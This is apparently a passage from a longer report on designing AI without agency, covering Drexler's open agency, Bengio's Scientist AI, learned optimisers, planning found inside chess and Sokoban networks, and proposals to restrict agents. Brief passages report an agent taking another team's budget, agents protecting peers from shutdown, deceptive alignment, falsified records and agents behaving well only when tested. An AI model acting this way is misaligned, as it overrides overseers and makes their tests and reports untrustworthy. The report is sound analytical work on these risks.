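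Some critics expect superintelligent systems to collude without communicating, because each could infer that others like it exist and would reason the same way. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that systems unlike them exist, including adversarial judges, and would see that deception is risky. His reply is plausible if the judges are different, but he reports no experiment that tests it.

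### How closely practice matches the proposal

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that systems with several components have become dominant and that AI "agents" mostly follow organised workflows instead of pursuing goals of their own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, partly agrees. In *Import AI 441* (2026), he credits Drexler with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as many interacting services instead of one inscrutable agent. Both are giving informed opinions without measurements. Drexler supports the claim about components by citing a 2024 article in which Berkeley researchers report that the best results increasingly come from such systems. That article concerns performance, however, and a system can have many components without separating the power to plan from the power to act.

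The agents in the 2026 safety tests often lacked that separation. In *Instrumental Choices*, the model that decided to take credits from another team's budget also made the transfer. In an open agency, the service carrying out the plan would have had no access to the other team's budget, or a separate checker could have blocked the transfer.

The hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 formed a system with many parts, but no person chose between their plans. Supplying goals as prompts lets people change those goals easily, but it also lets another agent supply a harmful one just as easily, as happened in this attack.

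Some research plans follow Drexler's design, and others depart from it. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad drafted a version of the design. He now considers the draft largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his programme at the British research funder ARIA, but still counts that programme as an open agency. Another ARIA programme thesis, by Obadia (2026), envisions AI agents as people's "faithful representatives", which continuously align to a person's preferences and negotiate for them. Such a representative would carry goals from one task to the next, which Drexler's services are meant to avoid.

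## How goal pursuit can arise in systems built without it

A set of services can behave like an agent even when no single service is one, and goal pursuit can also arise in a single model. A designer may train a model only to predict, then use it in a way that makes it part of an agent. The model may also copy goal-directed behaviour from its training text, or learn a planning procedure that nobody programmed.

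### From rating moves to playing them

Chess gives an example of how the way a predictor is used can turn it into an agent. In the Google DeepMind paper *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to predict the judgements of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of the engine about 24 years. Their largest network had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

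Given a position and a move, the network assigns probabilities to 128 ranges of winning chance, from 0% to 100%. A short piece of ordinary code averages these for each legal move and applies a rule:

move played = the legal move with the highest expected chance of winning

Suppose the network gives a move a 70% probability of leading to a position with a 60% chance of winning, and a 30% probability of leading to one with a 40% chance. The move's expected chance of winning is 54%, so the program chooses it over a move that is sure to lead to a position with a 52% chance.

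In blitz games, which last only a few minutes, the program reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Memory cannot explain the results, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Nobody programmed the network to search, either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the team behind the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, describes networks of similar size that play better with less computation. One of them can recognise a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break, and find the only move that draws.

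DeepMind's network assigns a value to each move but does not choose among them. The code picks the move with the highest value. If it picked the lowest, the program would play to lose with the same network. With the highest-value rule, the program maximises the expected result of the game, but it can only make legal chess moves and carries no plan from one move to the next.

Because the program kept no lasting plan and its training data gave every forced win the same value of 100%, it sometimes switched between different ways to win and risked a draw. In one game, a smaller version passed up a checkmate in three moves for a checkmate in five. The researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all scored above 99%.

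The rules of chess limit what such a program can do, but a scaffold can give a general predictor many more options. Suppose the hospital lets its predictor rate any action that someone can describe in a sentence, and the scaffold carries out the one with the lowest forecast.

| Proposed action | Chance of a recorded shortage |
|---|---|
| Order 40 boxes | 1.5% |
| Order 60 boxes | 0.5% |
| Ask the wards to postpone their requests | 0.3% |
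| Mark every ward as supplied in the records | 0% |

The scaffold falsifies the records, although every forecast in the table is accurate and the predictor has no preference about shortages.

### Whether a classifier of moves is an agent

Fornasiere and colleagues call a chess engine goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and contrast it with an ordinary classifier, which has no such preference. Critics of the Scientist AI reply that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and that it would become an agent once people called its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications", with no change inside the model. People can likewise describe a language model as merely predicting the next piece of text. According to these critics, we can learn little about what a system will do from a description that makes it sound non-agentic.

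Defenders answer that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. If people plan to respond differently, such an agent has to change its outputs to cause the same outcomes. An oracle that works as intended selects its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people do with the answers, except when a forecast influences the events it predicts.

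Both sides are right, but about different systems. When the hospital changes how much risk of a shortage it will accept, the orders change but the predictor's forecasts stay the same.

The defence is weaker when someone asks the oracle for a plan. If staff ask which message to the wards would be most likely to prevent a recorded shortage, the correct answer is a message selected for its effect, even if the oracle has no preference about shortages. Someone might also ask an oracle what code to put into a robot and install the answer without understanding it. A correct answer to such a question can steer events about as effectively as an agent's decision.

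Defenders also argue that some training methods are much more likely than others to produce an agent. Methods range from training a system on a company's share price while it acts in the world for years to scoring each of its answers against fixed records. Critics accept that the second method makes agency less likely, but they point out that agency is useful, so if this method needs more computation to reach the same ability, the extra computation may bring some agency back. The worry is reasonable, and only experiments could show which effect is larger.

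### Bengio's plan for an agent

Bengio now plans to deliberately build an agent from the predictor, as he told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, in April 2026. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, writes that the biggest practical objection to the Scientist AI had been that people want agents. Bengio said he could have explained the idea better, because he had focused on the predictor's lack of goals.

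The plan starts by asking the honest predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In symbols, which Bengio did not use in the interview, the score of an action a is

score(a) = P(user's goal and safety goal both achieved | a, context)

A policy then favours actions with high scores. In the pharmacy, marking every ward as supplied would certainly prevent a recorded shortage, but if the safety goal includes keeping the records accurate, this action cannot meet both goals and scores zero. Asking wards to postpone requests would score well only if the predictor forecast that no patient would suffer.

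The resulting system would choose actions by their expected outcomes, and the other four agent properties would depend on its design. The user's goal might cover one evening or ten years, and the scaffold might allow only four orders or any message at all. Bengio wants the system to pursue the goals people give it, under a safety condition, without acquiring goals of its own.

Bengio worries most that a policy trained separately by reinforcement learning could exploit the guardrail's mistakes, as the pharmacy's planner might. He considers a fully adversarial contest between the two hopeless, because no neural network is free of errors. He therefore proposes training the policy and the guardrail as one network that answers different kinds of questions, and avoiding optimising the policy where the guardrail is uncertain.

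The predictor would also estimate the uncertainty of its answers. Suppose it gives both a familiar order and an unusual message a 0.5% risk of harm, but its range of plausible values is 0.1% to 1% for the order and 0% to 30% for the message. A guardrail that rejects anything whose range extends above 2% would allow the order and block the message. This helps only if the network gives wide ranges for unfamiliar inputs, and it can mistakenly give narrow ones. Bengio said the mathematical guarantee does not formally need these uncertainty estimates.

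He expects that the agent, like the predictor, can be guaranteed to have only a vanishingly small chance of achieving any harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could not achieve. But the safety case by Bengio and colleagues does not cover agents, and extending it to them would require new arguments for several of its conditions.

| Condition in the predictor's safety case | Difficulty for an agent |
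|---|---|
| No training signal depends on the effects of outputs, even predicted effects | A learned policy favours actions because of their predicted effects |
| Withholding an answer is safe | An agent needs a default action, which may itself cause harm |
| Dangerous networks are rare among those with a similar loss | The loss and the set of dangerous networks both change when the network also proposes actions |
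| Limits on single answers keep the total risk low | An agent takes many steps towards one goal, so small risks may add up |

The first difficulty depends on how developers obtain the policy. If the scaffold only queries a finished predictor and picks the best action, the predictor's training doesn't change, so the argument about what that training produces still applies. The danger then comes from comparing many actions, because the one that looks best may be one whose risk the predictor has underestimated. If developers instead train the network further to propose actions, they change the weights that the guardrail also uses. They would then have to show that the agent is safe and show again that the guardrail is honest.

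### Goals copied from people

A model can also produce goal-directed behaviour without any rule for choosing the best action, because people with goals wrote its training text. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a language model often acts like an agent when it continues human text, "because humans are agents". This is especially likely when the context sets a goal. If a scaffold's prompt describes the model as an employee about to lose an important project, then in many plausible continuations the employee argues, delays or looks for allies. The model generates a likely continuation, and if it contains an email, the scaffold sends it.

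In a simple case, DeepMind trained a small network of 9 million parameters to name the chess move Stockfish would choose, without estimating how good any move was. It solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size trained to rate moves. Much of the gap came from the amount of data, since each position gives one best move but about thirty ratings. The designers did not specify any way for the first network to compare outcomes, but it learned to make moves that Stockfish chose for their outcomes.

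Copied behaviour of this kind need not adapt when circumstances change. If the rules changed so that checkmate lost the game, Stockfish's programmers could redirect its search, but the imitator would keep playing for checkmate. A language model is different because its training text contains many examples of people changing their plans when something gets in the way. To predict such text well, the model has to predict how a person with a certain goal would adapt. It may then pass the causal test for agency, at least while the context makes that person's behaviour the likely continuation.

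A model that copies people can acquire goals that change with the context, so it may write as a miser in one conversation and a saint in the next. But almost all human authors share some goals, such as staying alive. The model could therefore show a concern for staying alive in many unrelated tasks, even without a memory that connects them.

In the interview, Bengio gave peer preservation, in which AI systems disobey instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown, as a reason to think that this already happens. He found it hard to see how such behaviour, which has been observed, would help a system achieve its own goals or earn a reward, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human. Wiblin was surprised that Bengio emphasised imitation, since companies work hard to train models to be proactive agents with explicit goals. Bengio replied that he worried about both imitation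 and this training.

Peer preservation is suggestive evidence that models acquire human drives by imitating human text, but other explanations are possible. A model might protect another system because it expects users to lose something valuable without it, as some agents did when their memory held a clinic's only copy of its notes. Later training may also have rewarded cooperation with other systems. In their safety case, Bengio and colleagues say only that imitating human text "plausibly" leads to imitating human drives. A stronger test would compare models that differ only in whether their training text describes people protecting themselves and each other.

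Imitating text can reintroduce the first four agent properties to the degree that the people in the text showed them. The scaffold still determines which actions are available.

### Learned optimisers

Training may also produce a model that plans for itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the theory of how this could happen. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The pharmacy's reorder rule is not an optimiser either, for the same reason.

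In machine learning, a training procedure searches for network weights that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call this procedure the base optimiser and the measure it uses the base objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is a mesa-optimiser, and whatever its search favours is its mesa-objective. Developers choose only the base objective, and training keeps any mesa-objective that leads to good scores on the training tasks.

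The paper's example is a system that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. Two objectives fit this training equally well:

base objective = 1 if the system reaches a door, 0 otherwise

alternative objective = 1 if the system reaches something red, 0 otherwise

In a new maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, a system that had learned to seek red things instead of doors would still navigate well, but to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned. In a more troubling version, deceptive alignment, the network pursues the base objective during training only as a means to some other goal.

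Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that evolution selected, while humans plan, often for things other than having as many descendants as possible. They offer the comparison as an illustration and warn that it will not hold up under close examination.

The theory matters for non-agentic designs because a search can be useful even when the base objective doesn't mention long-term outcomes. DeepMind's chess network only had to match an engine's rating of one position at a time, but an internal search through likely replies would have improved its ratings. A predictor of hospital demand might be more accurate if it modeled the staff's plans.

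In 2019, goal pursuit arising in systems built without it was mostly a hypothetical possibility. Researchers had built search procedures into networks and had shown that recurrent networks could learn simple optimisation algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training produces optimisers were very poorly understood. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledged that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Experiments on game-playing networks have since tested part of the theory.

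### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets, and a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. They trained it by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps, without building in a search procedure or a model of how the boxes move. The network could still do extra computation before each move, because it processed its internal state three times before acting.

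Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for such sequences, they trained linear probes to predict two things about each square of the board. One was whether, and from which direction, the player would next step onto the square. The other was whether, and in which direction, the player would next push a box off it. Each probe was given only the network's activity for that square, and it did far better than a similar probe given the board itself.

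When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first marked a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route proved impossible. When the researchers kept the player still for the first five steps, the predicted paths became more accurate as the network kept processing.

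To find out whether the network used these plans, the researchers changed them. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the probes' patterns with random patterns of similar strength, in 200 levels of each type.

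| Layer changed | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns worked much better on average in every layer. Changing the Sokoban network's plan changed what the network did for the rest of the level. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues obtained from their language model, whose moves did not change when they altered a single layer where the probes had found its map.

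The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which a path changed for an apparently good reason. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, add evidence by examining the weights of a Sokoban network and working out part of its algorithm. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its memory. Its weights encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a path one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path take over. Programmers call this backtracking, and the network learned a form of it through reinforcement learning without anyone programming it.

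### A chess network that looks ahead

Researchers have found a more limited kind of planning in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network on its own. They selected puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, and made a slightly altered copy of each, for example by removing a piece. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its activity for one square, in one layer, with the activity produced by the altered copy.

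This made little difference for most squares, but it greatly reduced the network's preference for the right move when the square was where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply. Two further tests supported this result. Jenner and colleagues cut a single connection that carried information from that future square to the square of the immediate move, and the preference for the right move again fell by an unusual amount. They also trained probes that could read the future move from the network's activity. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the work and found signs that the network considers several lines of play. The network looks ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, though the signal at that depth is weak and varies with the type of puzzle.

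Finding such a procedure inside a network does not show that it controls the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner's tests showed that look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Of these puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. A separate part of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of these puzzles it rated the position after the right move higher.

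Sandmann and colleagues traced the errors to a learned preference for safe play that grew stronger in the late layers. When they adjusted the network's activity to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. The preference probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are mistakes. The result complicates safety inspections. An inspector who finds a plan in a network cannot assume that the network will follow it, and a network that fails a problem in every ordinary test may still be able to solve it.

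### Plans for one task and goals across tasks

The Sokoban and chess experiments show planning within a task, but not a goal that persists across tasks. The Sokoban network plans how to solve one level, and Leela's network looks a few moves ahead from one position. A system would show a persistent goal if it accepted a worse result in one task to get a better result in a later one, for example if Leela lost a game on purpose to make its next opponent careless. Training did not reward either network for doing this, because each level or game counted separately.

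The experiments also do not show a mesa-objective that conflicts with the training objective. The Sokoban network's plans served the purpose it was trained for, putting boxes on targets. Researchers found stored paths and a way to extend and prune them, but no separate representation of an objective for the paths to maximise. Leela's preference for safe play sometimes works against winning, but it looks more like a rule of thumb than a rival goal. The experiments support the claim that training can produce internal planning, but they do not show how often that planning would serve an unintended goal.

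A designer cannot rule out a long planning horizon within a task just by leaving out a planner. The Sokoban network had no search procedure until reinforcement learning produced one. Keeping a goal from lasting across tasks may be easier, since a designer can clear a system's memory and score each task separately. But a language model agent that keeps notes retains memory between tasks, and its model may bring similar goals to every task if it has copied them from people.

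Internal planning is harder to interpret in a predictor than in a game player. Suppose researchers find a three-day ordering plan inside a network that predicts what the head pharmacist will do. The plan may be the network's model of her plan, which an accurate predictor would need, or it may be the network's own. Changing it would change the prediction in either case, so the intervention that worked in Sokoban would not distinguish the two. The researchers would have to test whether the network's answers change when only the effects of those answers change. If the network is only forecasting her order, its answer should stay the same when the hospital stops acting on it and she never sees it.

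## What it costs to do without agents

Removing a system's agent properties, and keeping them from coming back, may make it work less well than an agent. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher and essayist, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this will nearly always happen. On this view, agents are worth more to their owners than tools that only give people information, because agents can act on their own. Agents also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn and how to use their computing time. Anyone who gives up agents would therefore fall behind those who don't.

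### Speed and the person in the loop

The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step of a process stays as slow as before, then however fast the other steps become,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the slow step takes)

In Branwen's example, a person who oversees a trading program accounts for half the delay in each decision, so even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed. That delay is too long for a trading firm, but a pharmacy that places one order each evening can wait ten minutes for a pharmacist.

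People can also make results worse. In advanced chess, where a person and an engine play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions. From about 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the person on the other side made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misplaced mouse click. Chess is a favourable case for removing people, though, because its rules never change and its inputs are never wrong. The Lion Air crew who switched off the stabiliser motor corrected an error the software could not detect.

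The economic claim supports autonomy more than it supports agency. The pharmacy's reorder rule also acts without human approval, and Knight Capital's router traded at full speed without comparing outcomes. Branwen contrasts agents with tools whose output a person must act on, which leaves out systems that act without approval and have no goal. These systems are as fast as agents when a designer can specify the right response in advance.

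### Choosing what to learn

The technical claim is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data. Suppose a laboratory wants to know, to within a twentieth of a degree, the temperature above which a drug spoils, and knows it lies between 0 and 50 degrees. A system that chooses each test temperature can halve the remaining range every time, so it needs about 10 tests. If the temperatures were picked at random, it would need on the order of a thousand.

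Some skills are hard to learn from records. A robot arm moving at random almost never grips an object, so a system that only studies records of those movements has almost no successes to learn from. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their actions don't show what those mistakes lead to. Branwen's best example is the Go program AlphaGo, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

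Branwen also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible systems, but training may not find them. As Branwen acknowledges, the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and this training can take much more computation. The proof also covers only performance and doesn't account for harm.

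Many of the actions in the essay are small, such as picking the next training example or deciding how long to work on a hard image. The system chooses them partly by their expected outcomes, but it can look just one training step ahead and be limited to the options in a fixed dataset. It can make such choices without a lasting goal or any control over the outside world. The examples therefore show that a little agency helps with learning, but not that the finished system has to be an agent.

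AI has also made much progress through prediction from fixed records. Michael Cohen, who worked on the sealed-room agent, said on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024 that language models got their strength from imitating human text, and that the reinforcement learning added afterwards was comparatively weak. Companies have since relied much more on reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if high-quality training data runs out, developers may be able to replace it with data that agents generate by acting in simulations and the real world. That would strengthen Branwen's case.

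### Letting the scaffold gather the evidence

In an appendix to their safety case, Bengio and colleagues answer a version of this argument, which holds that a competitive system must run experiments, ask questions and adapt, so a system without agency would be outcompeted. They reply that the whole system can do these things while the predictor stays non-agentic. The scaffold can search the web or query a database using criteria that people can inspect, and give the results to the predictor as context.

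Additional conditions are meant to keep hidden goals out. A lookup is allowed only if it makes the answer to the current query more accurate, and new documents must be contextualized first. If a program learns which lookups to make, its training must define success as better prediction, never as an effect on the world.

If the pharmacy's recorded stock suddenly fell, the scaffold could fetch a picture from a storeroom camera to check whether the scanner was at fault. Asking the wards how much they expect to need would be riskier, because the question might prompt them to hoard. The scaffold's criteria have to allow for the effects that gathering information can have.

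The reply works for evidence that a system needs while answering a question. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the kind of trial-and-error learning AlphaGo used, because training the predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude. They give no measurements of how well such a system would perform.

Bengio told Wiblin that the design might be more capable than current models. Wiblin doubted this, because AI companies would presumably be investing in it if that were true. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Training a version to match the leading models would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has raised.

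### Success, cost and errors

Branwen's examples compare programs with people, or one way of training with another. None of them gives the same model the same tasks twice, once as an agent and once inside a fixed workflow, where ordinary code determines the order of the steps. A fair comparison of that kind would have to include costs and errors as well as successes:

cost per task = cost of running the system + error rate × average cost of an error

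Suppose a fixed workflow costs €0.01 per order and gets 1% of orders wrong, while an agent costs €1 per order and gets 0.5% wrong. If a wrong order costs the hospital €100, the workflow is cheaper, at an average of €1.01 per order including errors, against €1.50 for the agent. If a wrong order costs €1,000, the agent is cheaper, at €6 against €10.01.

However, the two systems may make different kinds of error. The workflow can only order the wrong number of boxes, whereas an agent with access to messages and records can do more expensive damage. If the average error costs €2,000 for the agent and €1,000 for the workflow, the agent's total rises to €11 and its advantage disappears, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

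Running costs will probably matter less over time. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by at least a factor of four each year. At that rate, the agent's €1 would fall to about €0.06 in two years, and errors would account for nearly all of the difference.

### How far companies rely on agents

AI companies have already chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, attributes the choice to business sense and user demand.

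The leading companies also want AI to do more of their research. According to Wiblin, they are trying to have current models design the next generation as soon as possible. He thinks they will most likely automate this research fully and treat it as safe because an AI system that monitored itself reported no problems.

Genewein and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the automation of AI research had only just begun, although AI systems were plausibly already selecting or creating better training data for their successors. Progress could speed up if those successors did better research in turn. In that case, a company that kept agents out of its research would fall further and further behind, which would strengthen Branwen's economic claim.

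### Which tasks need an agent

How much a hospital would lose by doing without agents depends on the task.

| Task | Hospital example | What can work without an agent | What an agent might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Tomorrow's risk of a shortage | A predictor trained on records | A search for new evidence |
| One-off decision | Tonight's order | Forecasts and a rule for choosing from a list | Options that nobody listed |
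| Fast control | Keeping a refrigerator at 5 degrees | A feedback controller | Very little, because planning is slower |
| Long project in changing conditions | Moving the pharmacy to a new building | Workflows for the predictable parts | New plans when something unexpected happens |

A non-agentic procedure is usually enough for the first three tasks, as long as people can list the acceptable actions and conditions stay within the range the designers considered. Agents have the advantage in long projects because nobody can write a rule for every situation. Ten options at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible sequences.

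Long projects also give errors more chances to occur. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the project, the project succeeds only 36% of the time. If the system notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the project's success rate rises to 95%. A fixed workflow can retry only after the kinds of failure its programmers thought to check for. An agent may recover from other failures by replanning, the same ability that lets it get around restrictions.

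Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems recently moved a codebase of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These examples are good evidence that AI can complete long projects, though they took a lot of computing. They are weaker evidence of how often such projects fail. Mistakes are also unusually easy to correct in software, because a system can test a program many times before anyone uses it, whereas a hospital can move its pharmacy only once.

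### Proposals to restrict agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would restrict AI systems according to how much control people give up to them. On the lowest of their five levels, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. On the third, it chooses tools and their inputs, and on the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. On the highest, it writes and runs new code beyond limits set in advance. After considering 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency, they conclude that risks to people grow with autonomy. They find that some benefits grow too, but no clear benefit requires the highest level.

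Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is a good argument for human checks on any automatic system, with or without a goal. The dividing line is less convincing, because a model that writes and runs its own code on an isolated computer may be less dangerous than one limited to approved tools that include access to a bank account.

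Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long period. They argue that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting.

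Safety tests may not work on capable agents. Cohen explained on the podcast that it is too dangerous to test such an agent by giving it a real chance to escape human control. If the chance is fake, the agent may detect this and behave well until the test is over. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would not show that the method works on one that can recognise a test.

Cohen would identify dangerous systems by a list of capabilities and by the computation used to train them, and would exempt systems that purely imitate people. He accepts that these rules would also stop some harmless systems, and he would relax them as the science improves. But a fixed limit on computation would soon be too high. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁶ operations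 today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. The word "designed" is also a problem, because the Sokoban network learned to plan although nobody designed it to.

*Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator could read these sequences from a log more easily than it could measure how far ahead an agent plans. But a system can carry out a long sequence without a long plan, as the reorder rule does when it runs for years without approval.

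In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre argues for tool AI. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the essay gives his own opinions, which are compatible with the institute's position. Aguirre would prohibit systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous at once. He considers systems with one of these features the least worrying and thinks those with two need careful management. He wants an autonomous tool to come with a guarantee, meaning a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. In May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, he also called for legal liability, limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system.

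Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive, which he considers a real loss. He thinks surprisingly little else would be lost, and that people can build more powerful systems later if they learn to do so safely. This argument for waiting is strong if everyone waits, but if some countries or companies carry on, those that stop bear the losses without getting all of the safety.

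Others expect people to build agents whatever the rules say, so they think the priority should be making agents safer. The forum post *LLMs as a planning overhang* suggests that useful planning tools would make later agents more dangerous, because an agent could use them as soon as it was built. If so, it might be better to speed up work on agents and slow down work on the tools. Companies have since turned the same language models into both planning tools and agents, so it is largely too late to choose between them.

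Bengio plans to use a predictor first as a guardrail and then as the basis of an agent, which is a more cautious version of building with safeguards. He makes one exception, telling Wiblin that companies should not let untrusted AI systems design their successors, which the leading companies are trying to do.

| Position | What it would stop | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Systems that write and run code beyond set limits | Agents that use functions chosen by developers |
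| Cohen and colleagues | Highly capable long-term planners | Weaker planners and pure imitators |
| Aguirre | Systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous | Systems with one or two of those features |
| Agents with safeguards | Actions that a guardrail rates as too risky | Agents of any kind, if the safeguards work |

None of these proposals would necessarily prevent a hospital from automating its drug orders, even with a planner, as long as the planner stayed narrow and could not extend its own powers. The disagreement is about far more capable systems. Restrictions on those systems have to withstand the commercial pressure Branwen describes, while safeguards have to work on systems that may recognise when they are being tested, which is why Cohen prefers restrictions.

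### Honest tools and harmful users

People can still use a system that has no goals of its own to cause harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify harm as misuse when people deliberately use AI to cause it, and note that the AI may be working exactly as designed. For example, a drug wholesaler could use an accurate forecast of shortages to buy up stock before hospitals know they need it, then sell it to them at a much higher price. A more accurate forecast would make the scheme more profitable.

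Keep The Future Human describes how this could become much more serious. Someone who wants chemical weapons today has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to take part in an obvious crime. A capable tool could supply the expertise without the risk that anyone refuses. An agent that has absorbed some human values might also refuse, but a predictor has no values of its own, so its guardrail is the only safeguard, and anyone with a copy of the system could remove it.

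Bengio's safety case does not cover such misuse, but he takes the danger seriously. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he now sees a way to prevent the latter.

Limits on access make it harder for criminals to obtain powerful tools, but they also mean that fewer people have those tools. Aguirre acknowledges this tension and suggests publicly owned AI, along with assistants legally required to put their users first. Bengio proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and promise not to use it to dominate one another.
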